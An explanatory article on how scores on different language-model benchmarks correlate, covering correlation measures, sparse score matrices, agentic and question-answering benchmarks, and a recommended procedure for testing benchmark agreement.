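# Correlation between language-model benchmarks and the choice of which to run

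## What does it mean for two benchmarks to agree?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that people use to measure how well an AI system does something. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, there are benchmarks of mathematics, law, medicine, translation, programming and much else. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Running a benchmark takes time and money, and there are far more benchmarks than anyone can run, so it is useful to know which ones agree. If two benchmarks always rank models in the same order, running the second adds little. But two benchmarks can agree in one sense and disagree in another.

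The smallest unit of a benchmark is the item, a single question or task. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, has multiple-choice items in 57 subjects, including college chemistry. An item in a programming benchmark may require the model to fix a bug in real software. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right, though some benchmarks use other scales, and on a few of them a lower score is better. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a score of 0.31, which is good on a measure of toxic output but poor on a coding test. Anyone comparing benchmarks first has to make the scales run in the same direction, or two benchmarks that agree perfectly will appear to be perfect opposites.

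### The score matrix

A score matrix is a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Comparing two benchmarks means comparing their columns. A column can also represent a single test item, in which case each cell is typically 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one.

Most of the cells in a table of models and benchmarks are empty. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered published scores from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards. By May 2026 their table covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) held a score. After they merged near-duplicates and dropped every model with fewer than 15 scores and every benchmark with fewer than 8, 84 models and 133 benchmarks remained, with scores in only 23.3% of the cells.

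Some scores are missing because a set of evaluations can take days and thousands of dollars. Developers run what they consider worth running, so popular models on popular benchmarks end up over-represented. Other scores are missing because the newest benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out, and few people run the oldest benchmarks on the latest models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) paired 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 with 14 benchmarks and found scores for 42% of the combinations. MMLU, an older test, had scores for 77% of the models, while SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of repairing real software, had scores for 21%.

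Full matrices, with a score for every model on every test, exist where one organisation ran everything itself. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) uses one from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that put every model through the same tests. It covers 5,452 models and 57 MMLU subjects. Pooled collections are much sparser. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses a community store of results in which 59% of all pairs of models had no benchmark in common.

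The score in a filled cell also depends on how the test was run. As Batzner and colleagues recount, LLaMA 65B has two published MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8, because the tests were run with different software. That is an extreme case. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the ordinary variation between repeated runs of the same test at 1 to 3 points, and note that changing the test software can move a score by more than 5. Two columns can therefore disagree partly because different people ran the tests.

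### Why people compare benchmarks

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "benchmark agreement testing" for comparing a target benchmark, the one in question, with a reference benchmark that people already trust. The purpose of the comparison determines what counts as a good result.

The makers of a new benchmark often want to show that it measures what they designed it to measure, and they use high agreement with an established test of the same ability as evidence. Someone who has shortened a benchmark to save computing also needs high agreement, to show that the short version can replace the full one. But if the makers of a benchmark claim that it captures something existing tests miss, high agreement is evidence against their claim, so they look for disagreement. Disagreement alone would not prove the claim, because a benchmark that assigned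 scores at random would also disagree with existing tests. People who only use benchmarks have to decide which to run. They need only one of two near-duplicate chemistry tests, to take Smola's example, since the score on either predicts the score on the other.

### Three ways to put a number on it

Suppose *n* models have scores on both benchmarks, and write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the scores of model *i* on the first and the second. The Pearson correlation measures how nearly the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie on a straight line:

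$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average scores. A model adds a positive term to the numerator if it is above average on both benchmarks or below average on both, and a negative term if it is above on one and below on the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

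The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks: the best model on each benchmark gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on. If no two models tie, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model *i*, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's tau works on pairs of models. Take every possible pair and check whether both benchmarks put the same model ahead. With *C* pairs ordered alike and *D* pairs ordered oppositely,

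$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where the bottom is the total number of pairs.

Five invented models show how the three differ.

| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Rank on A | Rank on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 78 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 60 | 40 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 4 |

The average score is 70 on A and 60.6 on B. The products of the deviations from these averages sum to 1,060, and the squared deviations sum to 1,000 for A and 1,347.2 for B, so Pearson's correlation is 1,060 / √(1,000 × 1,347.2), or about 0.91. Four models' ranks differ by one place between the benchmarks and the fifth model's rank is the same, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Of the ten pairs of models, the benchmarks rank eight in the same order and two (models 1 and 2, and models 4 and 5) in opposite orders, so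 Kendall's tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

The same ten scores yield 0.91, 0.8 and 0.6, and all three values are correct. The models in the two swapped pairs are only 2 and 5 points apart on B. Swaps that small barely lower Pearson, but they lower tau as much as large ones would. A cut-off for "high" agreement chosen for one measure therefore cannot simply be applied to another.

Tau has the plainest meaning of the three. If there are no ties, every pair is ordered either alike or oppositely, so the share ordered alike and the share ordered oppositely add up to 1, and tau is the first minus the second. The share ordered alike must then be

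$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

and this is also the chance that the two benchmarks agree about which of two randomly chosen models is better. In the example it is (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%. A tau of 0.8 means 90%, and a tau of 0 means 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

Perlitz and colleagues require at least five shared models for a comparison, and Krakauer sets the same minimum. This is a low minimum, because five models form only ten pairs, and a single pair changing order moves tau by 0.2.

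### What a high correlation leaves open

All three measures ignore the level of the scores. If each of the five models scored 30 points lower on a benchmark C than on A, Pearson, Spearman and tau between A and C would all be 1, even though the best model would get 90% on A and 60% on C. This gap doesn't matter for picking the better of two models, but it matters a lot to someone who needs a model that is right nine times in ten.

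Spearman and tau also ignore the spacing between scores. Suppose an easy benchmark gives the five models 99, 98, 95, 80 and 50. The order is the same as on A, so both rank measures stay at 1. But the top three models are bunched near the ceiling and the points no longer lie on a line, so Pearson falls to 0.89. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes a database of benchmark results, uses Spearman because it expects the relationship between benchmarks to be curved, as progress on them is uneven and scores flatten near the top.

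Two benchmarks can correlate strongly and still measure different things. Among children of different ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Language models may be similar. Benchmarks ostensibly measure different things, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out, yet models tend to improve on many of them at once. Two benchmarks could therefore correlate strongly across old and new models while testing largely unrelated skills. The correlation would still be real and useful for prediction, but it would not support the claim that a model trained specifically to do better on one will improve on the other.

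### Principal components and the general factor

Ten benchmarks have 45 pairwise correlations, which researchers can summarise using principal components. They usually start by standardising each column of the score matrix, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark counts equally. A principal component is a weighted sum of a model's standardised scores. The first component uses the weights that make the models differ from one another as much as possible. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would increase the differences without limit. The second component does the same with the remaining variation, and so on.

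When two benchmarks correlate positively, the first component weights them equally and accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the total variation. For A and B above, that is about 96%, so one number per model captures nearly all the variation in the two columns. If A and B were uncorrelated, the share would be half, no more than either benchmark accounts for by itself.

When one quantity accounts for most of the shared variation across many benchmarks, researchers call it a general factor. Krakauer defines it as the first principal component and separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that scores rise and fall together closely enough for a single number to summarise them, and anyone can check this statistically. The second is that a single capacity inside the models causes this pattern, but the first claim can be true even if this one is false.

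### From school examinations to question answering

The argument over general factors began with studies of people. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Charles Spearman, the English psychologist after whom the rank correlation is named, compared boys' standing in their lessons with their ability to tell two musical tones apart. He played pairs of tones on a one-stringed instrument to boys at an English preparatory school, who wrote down which tone was higher. The school supplied their order in classics, French, English, mathematics and music.

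The resulting table leaves out the boys who had no music lessons. Every correlation in it is positive, from 0.40 between music and telling tones apart to 0.83 between classics and French. Oddly, telling tones apart correlated more strongly with classics (0.66) than with music. Spearman concluded that different branches of intellectual activity correlate because all are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function", but added that the principle needed far more evidence before anyone could accept it as general. Psychologists still dispute what the pattern means. Krakauer relates that later critics showed positive correlations also arise when tests draw on overlapping sets of many separate processes, with no single function behind them.

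*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021), by Liu, Lee and colleagues, is an early study of the same kind in language processing. At the time, researchers developed many of their methods on a few popular benchmarks, above all SQuAD, in which a system finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. This raised the worry that the improvements worked only on SQuAD. Liu and colleagues tested whether 32 question-answering benchmarks ranked 20 methods from 2016 to 2020 similarly, a property they named concurrence.

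Liu and colleagues trained each method separately on each benchmark's own training examples, then tested it on held-out questions from that benchmark. They were therefore comparing methods for building a system, whereas an evaluator today usually runs the same finished model on every benchmark. The distinction mattered because earlier work had shown that a system trained only on SQuAD did badly on other benchmarks. A method could therefore work well on several benchmarks even if a system trained on one of them did badly on the rest.

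Among six benchmarks with questions written by people, tau ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. By the formula above, any two of them ordered about 85% to 97% of the pairs of methods the same way, even though one concentrated on arithmetic and another on combining several facts. The clear exception was bAbI, a set of artificial tasks about a simulated toy world, where methods scored either near-perfectly or near chance, which left little to rank them by. Most of the training data was unnecessary for ranking the methods. With 20,000 of SQuAD's 88,000 training examples, tau with the full version was still 0.94, and with 1,000 it fell to 0.77.

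Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark from nonsense text. Each passage was 150 words drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 68,000, and each question was a scrambled copy of the words around the answer, with some replaced by related words and some dropped. The benchmark agreed closely with SQuAD on the older methods, which were not pre-trained on large amounts of text, presumably because both benchmarks rewarded matching the words of the question to similar words in the passage. The agreement did not hold for the pre-trained methods, even when the passages were real Wikipedia text. Tau for those methods was then −0.19, which means that the two benchmarks put only about 40% of the pairs of methods in the same order.

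## How strongly do scores on different benchmarks correlate?

Epoch AI publishes a matrix of Spearman correlations between benchmarks in its database, and the median correlation is 0.73. Every pair of benchmarks in the matrix must have at least five models in common. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 for two from different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test would. The matrix's web page gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17, and swaps the two category medians in one passage. Epoch AI's newsletter gives 15 benchmarks and reports the higher median for pairs from the same category, which is consistent with the rest of the page.

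A correlation of 0.73 is easier to judge as a share of model pairs, but the conversion needs an assumption about the scores. The usual one is that they are jointly normal, which means roughly that the models form an oval cloud on a plot of one benchmark against the other, densest in the middle. If *r* is the Pearson correlation, then

$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

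A Spearman correlation of 0.73 implies a Pearson's *r* of about 0.746 and a Kendall's tau of about 0.54, so the two benchmarks order about 77% of model pairs the same way. The same calculation gives 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for benchmarks in different ones. It assumes that each benchmark's scores could be rescaled, without reordering any models, to make the two sets jointly normal. The raw scores don't have to be normal, because Spearman and tau depend only on ranks.

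| Spearman | Kendall's tau | Model pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 75% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 96% |

A single correlation in the matrix can be far off when it is based on few models. If two benchmarks are unrelated, all 120 possible orders of five models are equally likely, and 14 of them give a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more, so the benchmarks would look strongly related about 12% of the time. The median is much steadier because it is taken over all 105 pairs of the 15 benchmarks, though many of those pairs share the same models.

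Epoch AI also warns that the correlations depend on when the tested models were released. METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete (by how long they take a person), has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so it is more likely to rank some of them differently from other tests. The median correlation of 0.73 comes from a mixture of old and new models, so it is probably too high for someone comparing only current ones.

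### Six benchmarks on one leaderboard

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard scores every model on six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. BBH contains hard reasoning tasks, MATH has competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. MuSR tests deduction from long stories, such as murder mysteries, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

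*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) computed the Spearman correlations among the six benchmarks over 4,576 models. All 15 correlations are positive, but they vary widely. BBH and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96, which corresponds to ranking about 91% of model pairs in the same order, although BBH is supposed to test reasoning and MMLU-Pro mainly knowledge. IFEval and MuSR correlate at only 0.32, which corresponds to about 61% of pairs.

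The correlation between BBH and MMLU-Pro scores remains strong within narrower groups of models. Sha and Zhao recomputed it for seven such groups, including the Qwen and Llama families and several size ranges. The correlation ranged from 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 0.97 in the Qwen family.

The correlations between other pairs depend heavily on which models are included. Sha and Zhao also examined 188 models with public scores on the benchmarks' subtasks, a group in which well-known models were overrepresented. In this group, six of the 15 correlations were negative.

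| Pair of benchmarks | Spearman, all 4,576 models | Spearman, 188 selected models |
|---|---|---|
| BBH and MMLU-Pro | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| MATH and MuSR | 0.50 | −0.64 |
| IFEval and MuSR | 0.32 | −0.31 |

MATH and MuSR have a fairly strong positive correlation in the full set of models but a strong negative one in the selected set. By the conversion above, they rank about two-thirds of model pairs in the same order in the full set and only about 27% in the selected set. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the sets' different mixes of model sizes.

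The leaderboard's figures are also less certain than its large number of models suggests. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many entries are fine-tuned versions or mergers of a small number of original models. A hundred variants of one model carry much less information than a hundred models trained separately. If one family happens to be good at both BBH and MMLU-Pro, all its variants repeat the coincidence. The correlations still describe the leaderboard accurately, but they are a less certain guide to models from other developers.

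### Subjects and task types within a benchmark

MMLU-Pro reports separate scores for 14 subjects, including biology, economics and computer science. According to Sha and Zhao, the average Spearman correlation between two subjects is 0.95. Mathematics and physics correlate most strongly, at 0.99. An evaluator who ran only one subject would get nearly the same ranking of models as from the whole test, so the separate subject scores add little information about how models rank.

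Some of this closeness comes from the way the test works. A model answers all the subjects in the same format and usually in the same run, so differences in software or settings can't make the scores diverge as they can between two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro also has more than 12,000 questions, or close to 900 per subject on average, so each subject's score contains little random error.

Scores on categories that require different behaviour can correlate less, or even negatively. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, and divides its tasks into 20 categories. Using results for 109 models, Sha and Zhao sorted these into seven groups, putting together categories that ranked models similarly. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript are in the same group, with correlations of up to 0.84, and the two web-search categories correlate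 at 0.91. But one category, in which none of the available functions is relevant to the user's request, correlates negatively with most of the others.

Correlations between separate benchmarks of the same broad ability usually fall between these extremes. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compares benchmarks within three domains using Kendall's tau. In general reasoning, BBH and DROP (a test of reading and arithmetic) have a tau of 0.85, which means they rank about 92% of model pairs in the same order. AIME 2024, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, has a tau of about 0.62 to 0.71 with other mathematics benchmarks. This is slightly stronger than the correlation for Epoch AI's typical pair of benchmarks in the same category, whose Spearman correlation of 0.79 corresponds to a tau of about 0.59.

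IFEval has the weakest correlations on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but *Benchmark^2* reports a tau of 0.80 between it and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. A benchmark that looks independent in one collection may therefore correlate strongly with a benchmark in another.

### Agentic benchmarks compared with one another

An agentic benchmark gives a model tools and a task that takes many steps, such as repairing a program or finding something on the web. The software that connects the model to the tools and tracks its progress is called a scaffold, or harness. The score depends on both the model and the scaffold, which makes benchmarks harder to compare.

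In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) averaged each model's scores on the nine benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover web navigation, customer service, scientific programming and similar work. They then checked how well these averages predicted the ranking of models on four benchmarks from outside the leaderboard, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and τ²-bench, which tests customer-service conversations. They repeated the comparison using an adjusted estimate of each model's strength instead of the average.

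| Outside benchmark | Shared models | Tau with simple average (95% interval) | Tau with adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 (0.31 to 0.75) | 0.77 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 (−0.17 to 0.87) | 0.81 |
| BFCL v4 | 7 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 0.84) | 0.71 |
| τ²-bench | 6 | 0.33 (−0.52 to 0.85) | 0.87 |

The simple averages have a mean tau of 0.46 with the outside benchmarks, so they order about 73% of model pairs the same way, close to the 75% for Epoch AI's benchmarks from different categories. This suggests that agentic benchmarks agree with one another about as well as a mathematics test agrees with a coding test. But three of the four intervals include zero, and only the SWE-bench Verified figure is based on more than seven models.

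The adjustment deals with gaps in the leaderboard, where many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing. Because of these gaps, a model's simple average depends partly on which combinations it includes. Hardy and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits each result into contributions from the model, the scaffold, the task, the benchmark and their combinations, then ranked the models by their own contribution alone. The mean tau rose to 0.79, which means about 89% of pairs were in the same order. For τ²-bench, whose six models form 15 pairs, the number in the same order rose from 10 to 14. With so few models the size of the gain is uncertain, but it occurred on all four benchmarks. Some of the apparent disagreement between agentic benchmarks therefore comes from how people ran them.

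Changing the scaffold can change how models rank, even on the same tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimated how consistently two scaffolds would rank the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. They estimated 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, in which agents use live websites. Both estimates are rough because they are based on so few scaffolds.

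This is compatible with *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which found that the choice of model changed scores about five times as much as the choice of scaffold. The paper measured each scaffold's average effect across all models, and a scaffold that helps some models and hurts others can reorder them without changing that average.

Shi and colleagues have the fullest data on agentic benchmarks. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each with two scaffolds, on 54 benchmarks and got a score for every combination, at a cost of more than $300,000. They conclude that model rankings are "usually highly correlated" across benchmarks, meaning that better models tend to be better at many things instead of dominating separate niches.

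To measure overlap, they looked for a set of benchmarks that overlapped as little as possible, starting with the one that had the weakest average correlation with the others. At each step they added the benchmark whose strongest correlation with any already in the set was lowest. Once the set had 12 benchmarks, each of the remaining 42 had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with at least one of them. A typical pair could still correlate below 0.7, because that figure describes only each remaining benchmark's strongest correlation with the 12.

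The 12 benchmarks also don't necessarily measure 12 different things. The first two in the set, CodePDE and LiveCodeBench, are both programming tests, yet their correlation is only 0.01 in absolute value. CodePDE has just five tasks, so luck has a large effect on its scores, and the best models score near the maximum on LiveCodeBench. Another of the 12 has only eight tasks. The 16 rows of the matrix cover only eight models, each appearing twice, so a single unusual model can shift a correlation considerably.

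*Before They Can Solve* (2026) ranks ten models on two widely used agentic benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and two of the models account for most of the disagreement between the rankings. Kimi K2 falls from fourth on SWE-bench Verified to eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma 4 26B rises from ninth to sixth. These changes force at least three other models to shift by one place, so the sum of squared rank differences is at least 28. The Spearman correlation can then be no higher than 1 − (6 × 28)/990, or 0.83, even if the other models are otherwise in the same order.

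Correlations between tests of models meant to control robots vary just as much. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) compares 12 such benchmarks using published scores and finds some highly redundant and others largely unique. The most similar pair is Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, both of which require a model to point to a location in an image.

### Agentic benchmarks compared with question answering

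Question-answering tests are much cheaper to run than agentic ones, so it matters whether they rank models the same way. The results conflict.

*AgentVQA* (2026) introduces a benchmark of the visual understanding that agents need. The benchmark's Spearman correlation is 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (university-level questions with images), 0.59 with GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). The paper treats these moderate correlations as evidence that general visual reasoning does not reliably predict agentic competence. By contrast, the benchmark's spatial-planning part correlates at 0.895 with an interactive test of spatial tasks across 12 models.

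Small samples may partly explain the low correlations. The comparison used 150 questions from GPQA Diamond and 250 from each of the other two tests. A score of 80% on 150 questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, found a much closer connection. They used scores for 14 models on 19 ordinary benchmarks and four agentic ones, including SWE-bench Verified and GAIA, a test of general assistants. For each agentic benchmark, they selected the questions from the ordinary benchmarks whose results best tracked its scores, then used those questions to predict the score of a held-out model. With about 100 questions, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.80, and the predictions ranked about 85% of model pairs correctly.

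This experiment used questions chosen because they rank models similarly to the agentic benchmark, so scores on a whole ordinary benchmark could correlate with it less. Even so, the result shows that scores on questions that are cheap to run provide much of the information needed to rank agents.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report that SWE-bench Verified correlates strongly with AIME and MATH-500 (a shortened version of MATH), even though fixing a bug in a large program has little obvious in common with solving a competition math problem. They find a similar but noisier pattern for Terminal-Bench. However, any two benchmarks in their table often have scores for only 5 to 12 of the same models.

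*APTBench* (2025) reports the opposite result. It compares scores on five general benchmarks, including MMLU, BBH and GSM8K (school-level arithmetic problems), with scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and two parts of τ²-bench. The Pearson correlations are weak and most are negative. The paper concludes that agentic work requires distinct skills and that general benchmarks predict performance on it poorly.

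The difference probably comes partly from the tests and models compared. Strong models score close to the maximum on MMLU and GSM8K, so a gap of a point or two between them may be mostly noise, while AIME still separated many of the models in the table Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled. Their models also range from Llama 3.2 1B, with about one billion parameters, to GPT-5.5, and such a wide range of strength can produce a high correlation by itself.

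Buyers can therefore safely expect a much stronger model to do better on most benchmarks, including agentic ones. The evidence is far weaker for leading models of similar strength, which are the ones most buyers compare. If an agentic benchmark and GPQA correlate at 0.6 among such models, they may measure different abilities, or they may both measure the same ability with noise, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

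## How should agreement between benchmarks be tested?

Two people can compare the same two benchmarks without error and still report very different correlations. Perlitz and colleagues traced such differences to the choice of reference benchmark, the models compared, and the measure of correlation, including how high it must be to count as agreement. Their study, also titled *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, uses results for more than 200 models and over 40 benchmarks. The results end in January 2024, so the correlations are out of date, but the method still applies and recent papers still have the same problems.

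### The reference benchmark

People who introduce a benchmark usually compare it with only one or two established ones, because few others have scores for enough of the same models. Their choice can determine whether agreement looks mediocre or strong, even when either reference would seem reasonable. For example, Perlitz and colleagues compared Alpaca v2, a test of instruction following, with two other tests of general chat ability, using 20 models picked at random. Its Kendall's tau was 0.57 with MT-Bench, a set of conversations with several turns, and 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Alpaca v2 therefore ordered about 79% of model pairs the same way as MT-Bench and 91% the same way as Chatbot Arena.

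Benchmarks can also agree because they mark answers in the same way. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined which pairs ranked the models alike. One part of the study covered tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests). Some of these tests are multiple-choice, others look for an exact answer, and others use a second language model as a judge. Pairs that both used a judge agreed more. Once Desai and colleagues allowed for this, pairs that tested the same thing agreed no more than other pairs.

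A new reasoning test that uses a model as judge may agree with an established one partly because both are judged that way. But tests with judge models don't always agree most with each other. Alpaca v2 and MT-Bench both use one, yet Alpaca v2 agreed better with the human votes of Chatbot Arena than with MT-Bench.

Agreement with a suitable reference also means little if the benchmark agrees just as well with tests of other capabilities. Desai and colleagues found that tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as tests of the same capability. A high correlation with an established reasoning test is therefore weak evidence that a new benchmark measures reasoning in particular.

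A benchmark can be compared with two groups of others: tests of what it supposedly measures and tests of something else. The comparison subtracts its average correlation with the first group from its average correlation with the second, ignoring plus and minus signs. In one study, the accuracy score of BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This may be because many BBQ questions describe a situation that doesn't contain the answer, and the model has to recognise this. A model may get them wrong because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

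### The models

Chance has a large effect on measured agreement when the test includes few models. Perlitz and colleagues found that tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they included. When they drew many small random sets of models, the standard deviation of tau across sets approached 0.25.

Statistical theory gives a similar picture. If two benchmarks are unrelated and no models tie, the standard deviation of tau over *n* models is

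$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}}$$

When two benchmarks are unrelated, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau between their rankings is 0.41 for five models, 0.25 for ten, 0.16 for 20 and 0.10 for 50. Tau varies less when the benchmarks are related, but a precise estimate still requires far more than five models.

Agreement between benchmarks also depends on how close the models are in strength. Perlitz and colleagues compared random sets of models with sets of models adjacent in the ranking, such as those in places 3 to 7. Adjacent models gave lower correlations, and the difference was greatest in the smallest sets. Two benchmarks could agree well over a wide range of models but poorly over the top five. Different benchmarks almost never had the same top three models in the same order.

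Agreement was highest among the weakest models, where the average tau was just under 0.5. It was under 0.2 among the middle models and about 0.3 among the strongest. The weakest models' scores were much more spread out, which probably explains the higher agreement. Perlitz and colleagues found no such explanation for the difference between the middle and the top, and they advise against concluding from it that evaluators should drop older models or change benchmarks often.

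### The measure and the threshold

Researchers often call agreement high if the correlation exceeds a threshold, but they use different thresholds and measures. In their study of question answering, Liu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for both a rank correlation and the Pearson correlation. Another group used only a rank correlation, with a threshold of 0.7.

Across the benchmark pairs that Perlitz and colleagues examined, the Pearson correlation was about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau. This is roughly what we would expect if scores are jointly normal, since a tau of 0.6 then corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.81. A threshold of 0.8 therefore requires two benchmarks to order 90% of model pairs the same way if it applies to tau, but only about 80% if it applies to Pearson.

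Even with a single measure of agreement, no fixed threshold suits every comparison. A Kendall's tau of 0.6 would be unremarkable for 20 models of very different strength but impressive for five models of similar strength.

### A standard procedure

Perlitz and colleagues recommend a procedure that deals with all three choices:

1. Collect all the established benchmarks that suit the purpose. To check a shortened version of a general benchmark, for instance, these would be all the available general benchmarks.
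2. On each one, calculate every model's win rate, the share of the other models that it beats. Average each model's win rates to get an aggregate reference.
3. Pick at least ten models, and preferably more, at random from the full range of sizes, designs and training methods.
4. Calculate the correlation between the target benchmark and the aggregate reference over these models.
5. Calculate the same correlation for other existing benchmarks, and see where the target falls among them.
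6. Repeat the comparison for groups of neighbouring models, for example groups of 5, 10 and 20, and report each result separately.

Win rates can be averaged across benchmarks that score in percentages, ratings or minutes, because they depend only on how the models rank. Suppose a model ranks first, third and second among 11 models on three benchmarks. It beats ten models on the first benchmark, eight on the second and nine on the third, so its average win rate is 0.9.

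The fifth step replaces the fixed threshold with a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the target's correlation differs from the average for other benchmarks:

$$z = \frac{r_{\text{target}} - \bar{r}_{\text{others}}}{s_{\text{others}}}$$

Perlitz and colleagues count the target as agreeing if *z* is above −1. If other benchmarks have an average tau of 0.70 with the reference and a standard deviation of 0.10, a target with a tau of 0.63 passes (*z* = −0.7) and one with a tau of 0.55 fails (*z* = −1.5).

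To see how much the procedure helps, they compared how much the correlation varied from test to test when researchers made these choices arbitrarily and when researchers followed the recommendations.

| Recommendation followed | Standard deviation of the correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| Aggregate reference | 0.23 |
| Consistent choice of measure | 0.23 |
| More models, picked at random | 0.20 |
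| All three | 0.10 |

With a standard deviation of 0.31, a typical correlation of 0.6 could easily come out as 0.3 or 0.9. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the correlation would usually fall between 0.5 and 0.7.

One weakness of the z-score is that it only compares benchmarks with one another. If their correlations are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of benchmarks will score below −1 however well they all agree. A target benchmark with a tau of 0.85 would fail if the others clustered tightly around 0.92, and one with a tau of 0.3 could pass if the others also agreed poorly. Readers need the correlation itself as well as the pass or fail result.

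Testing a random selection from the whole range of models tends to give a high, stable correlation between benchmarks, which is useful for someone deciding whether to replace a very weak model with a strong one. Someone choosing between two leading models needs the correlations among models with similar scores, which are lower and less certain.

Perlitz and colleagues also released a software package, BenchBench, that carries out the procedure. The user selects the reference benchmarks, gets a list of models to test, enters their scores on the new benchmark and receives a report. A public leaderboard made with the same software ranks existing benchmarks by how well they agree with a chosen reference. The researchers left some well-known benchmarks out of the original study because of missing scores. For example, they excluded HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford University, because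 too few of its models had scores on the other benchmarks.

### Why similar models lower the correlation

The lower correlation among neighbours doesn't require the benchmarks to measure anything different at the top. Suppose that a model's scores on two benchmarks are

$$x = a + u, \qquad y = a + v$$

where *a* is an ability that both benchmarks measure, and *u* and *v* are peculiar to each benchmark and unrelated to each other and to *a*. If *a* has standard deviation $\sigma_a$ and both *u* and *v* have standard deviation $\sigma_u$, the correlation is the shared variance divided by the total variance:

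$$r = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and the benchmark-specific part of their scores has a standard deviation of 4, the correlation between two benchmarks is 100/(100 + 16), or 0.86. Keeping only models of similar strength, so that the standard deviation of ability falls to 3, lowers the correlation to 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36, even though the benchmarks are the same. This effect is called range restriction.

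| Standard deviation of ability | Correlation | Model pairs ordered alike |
|---|---|---|
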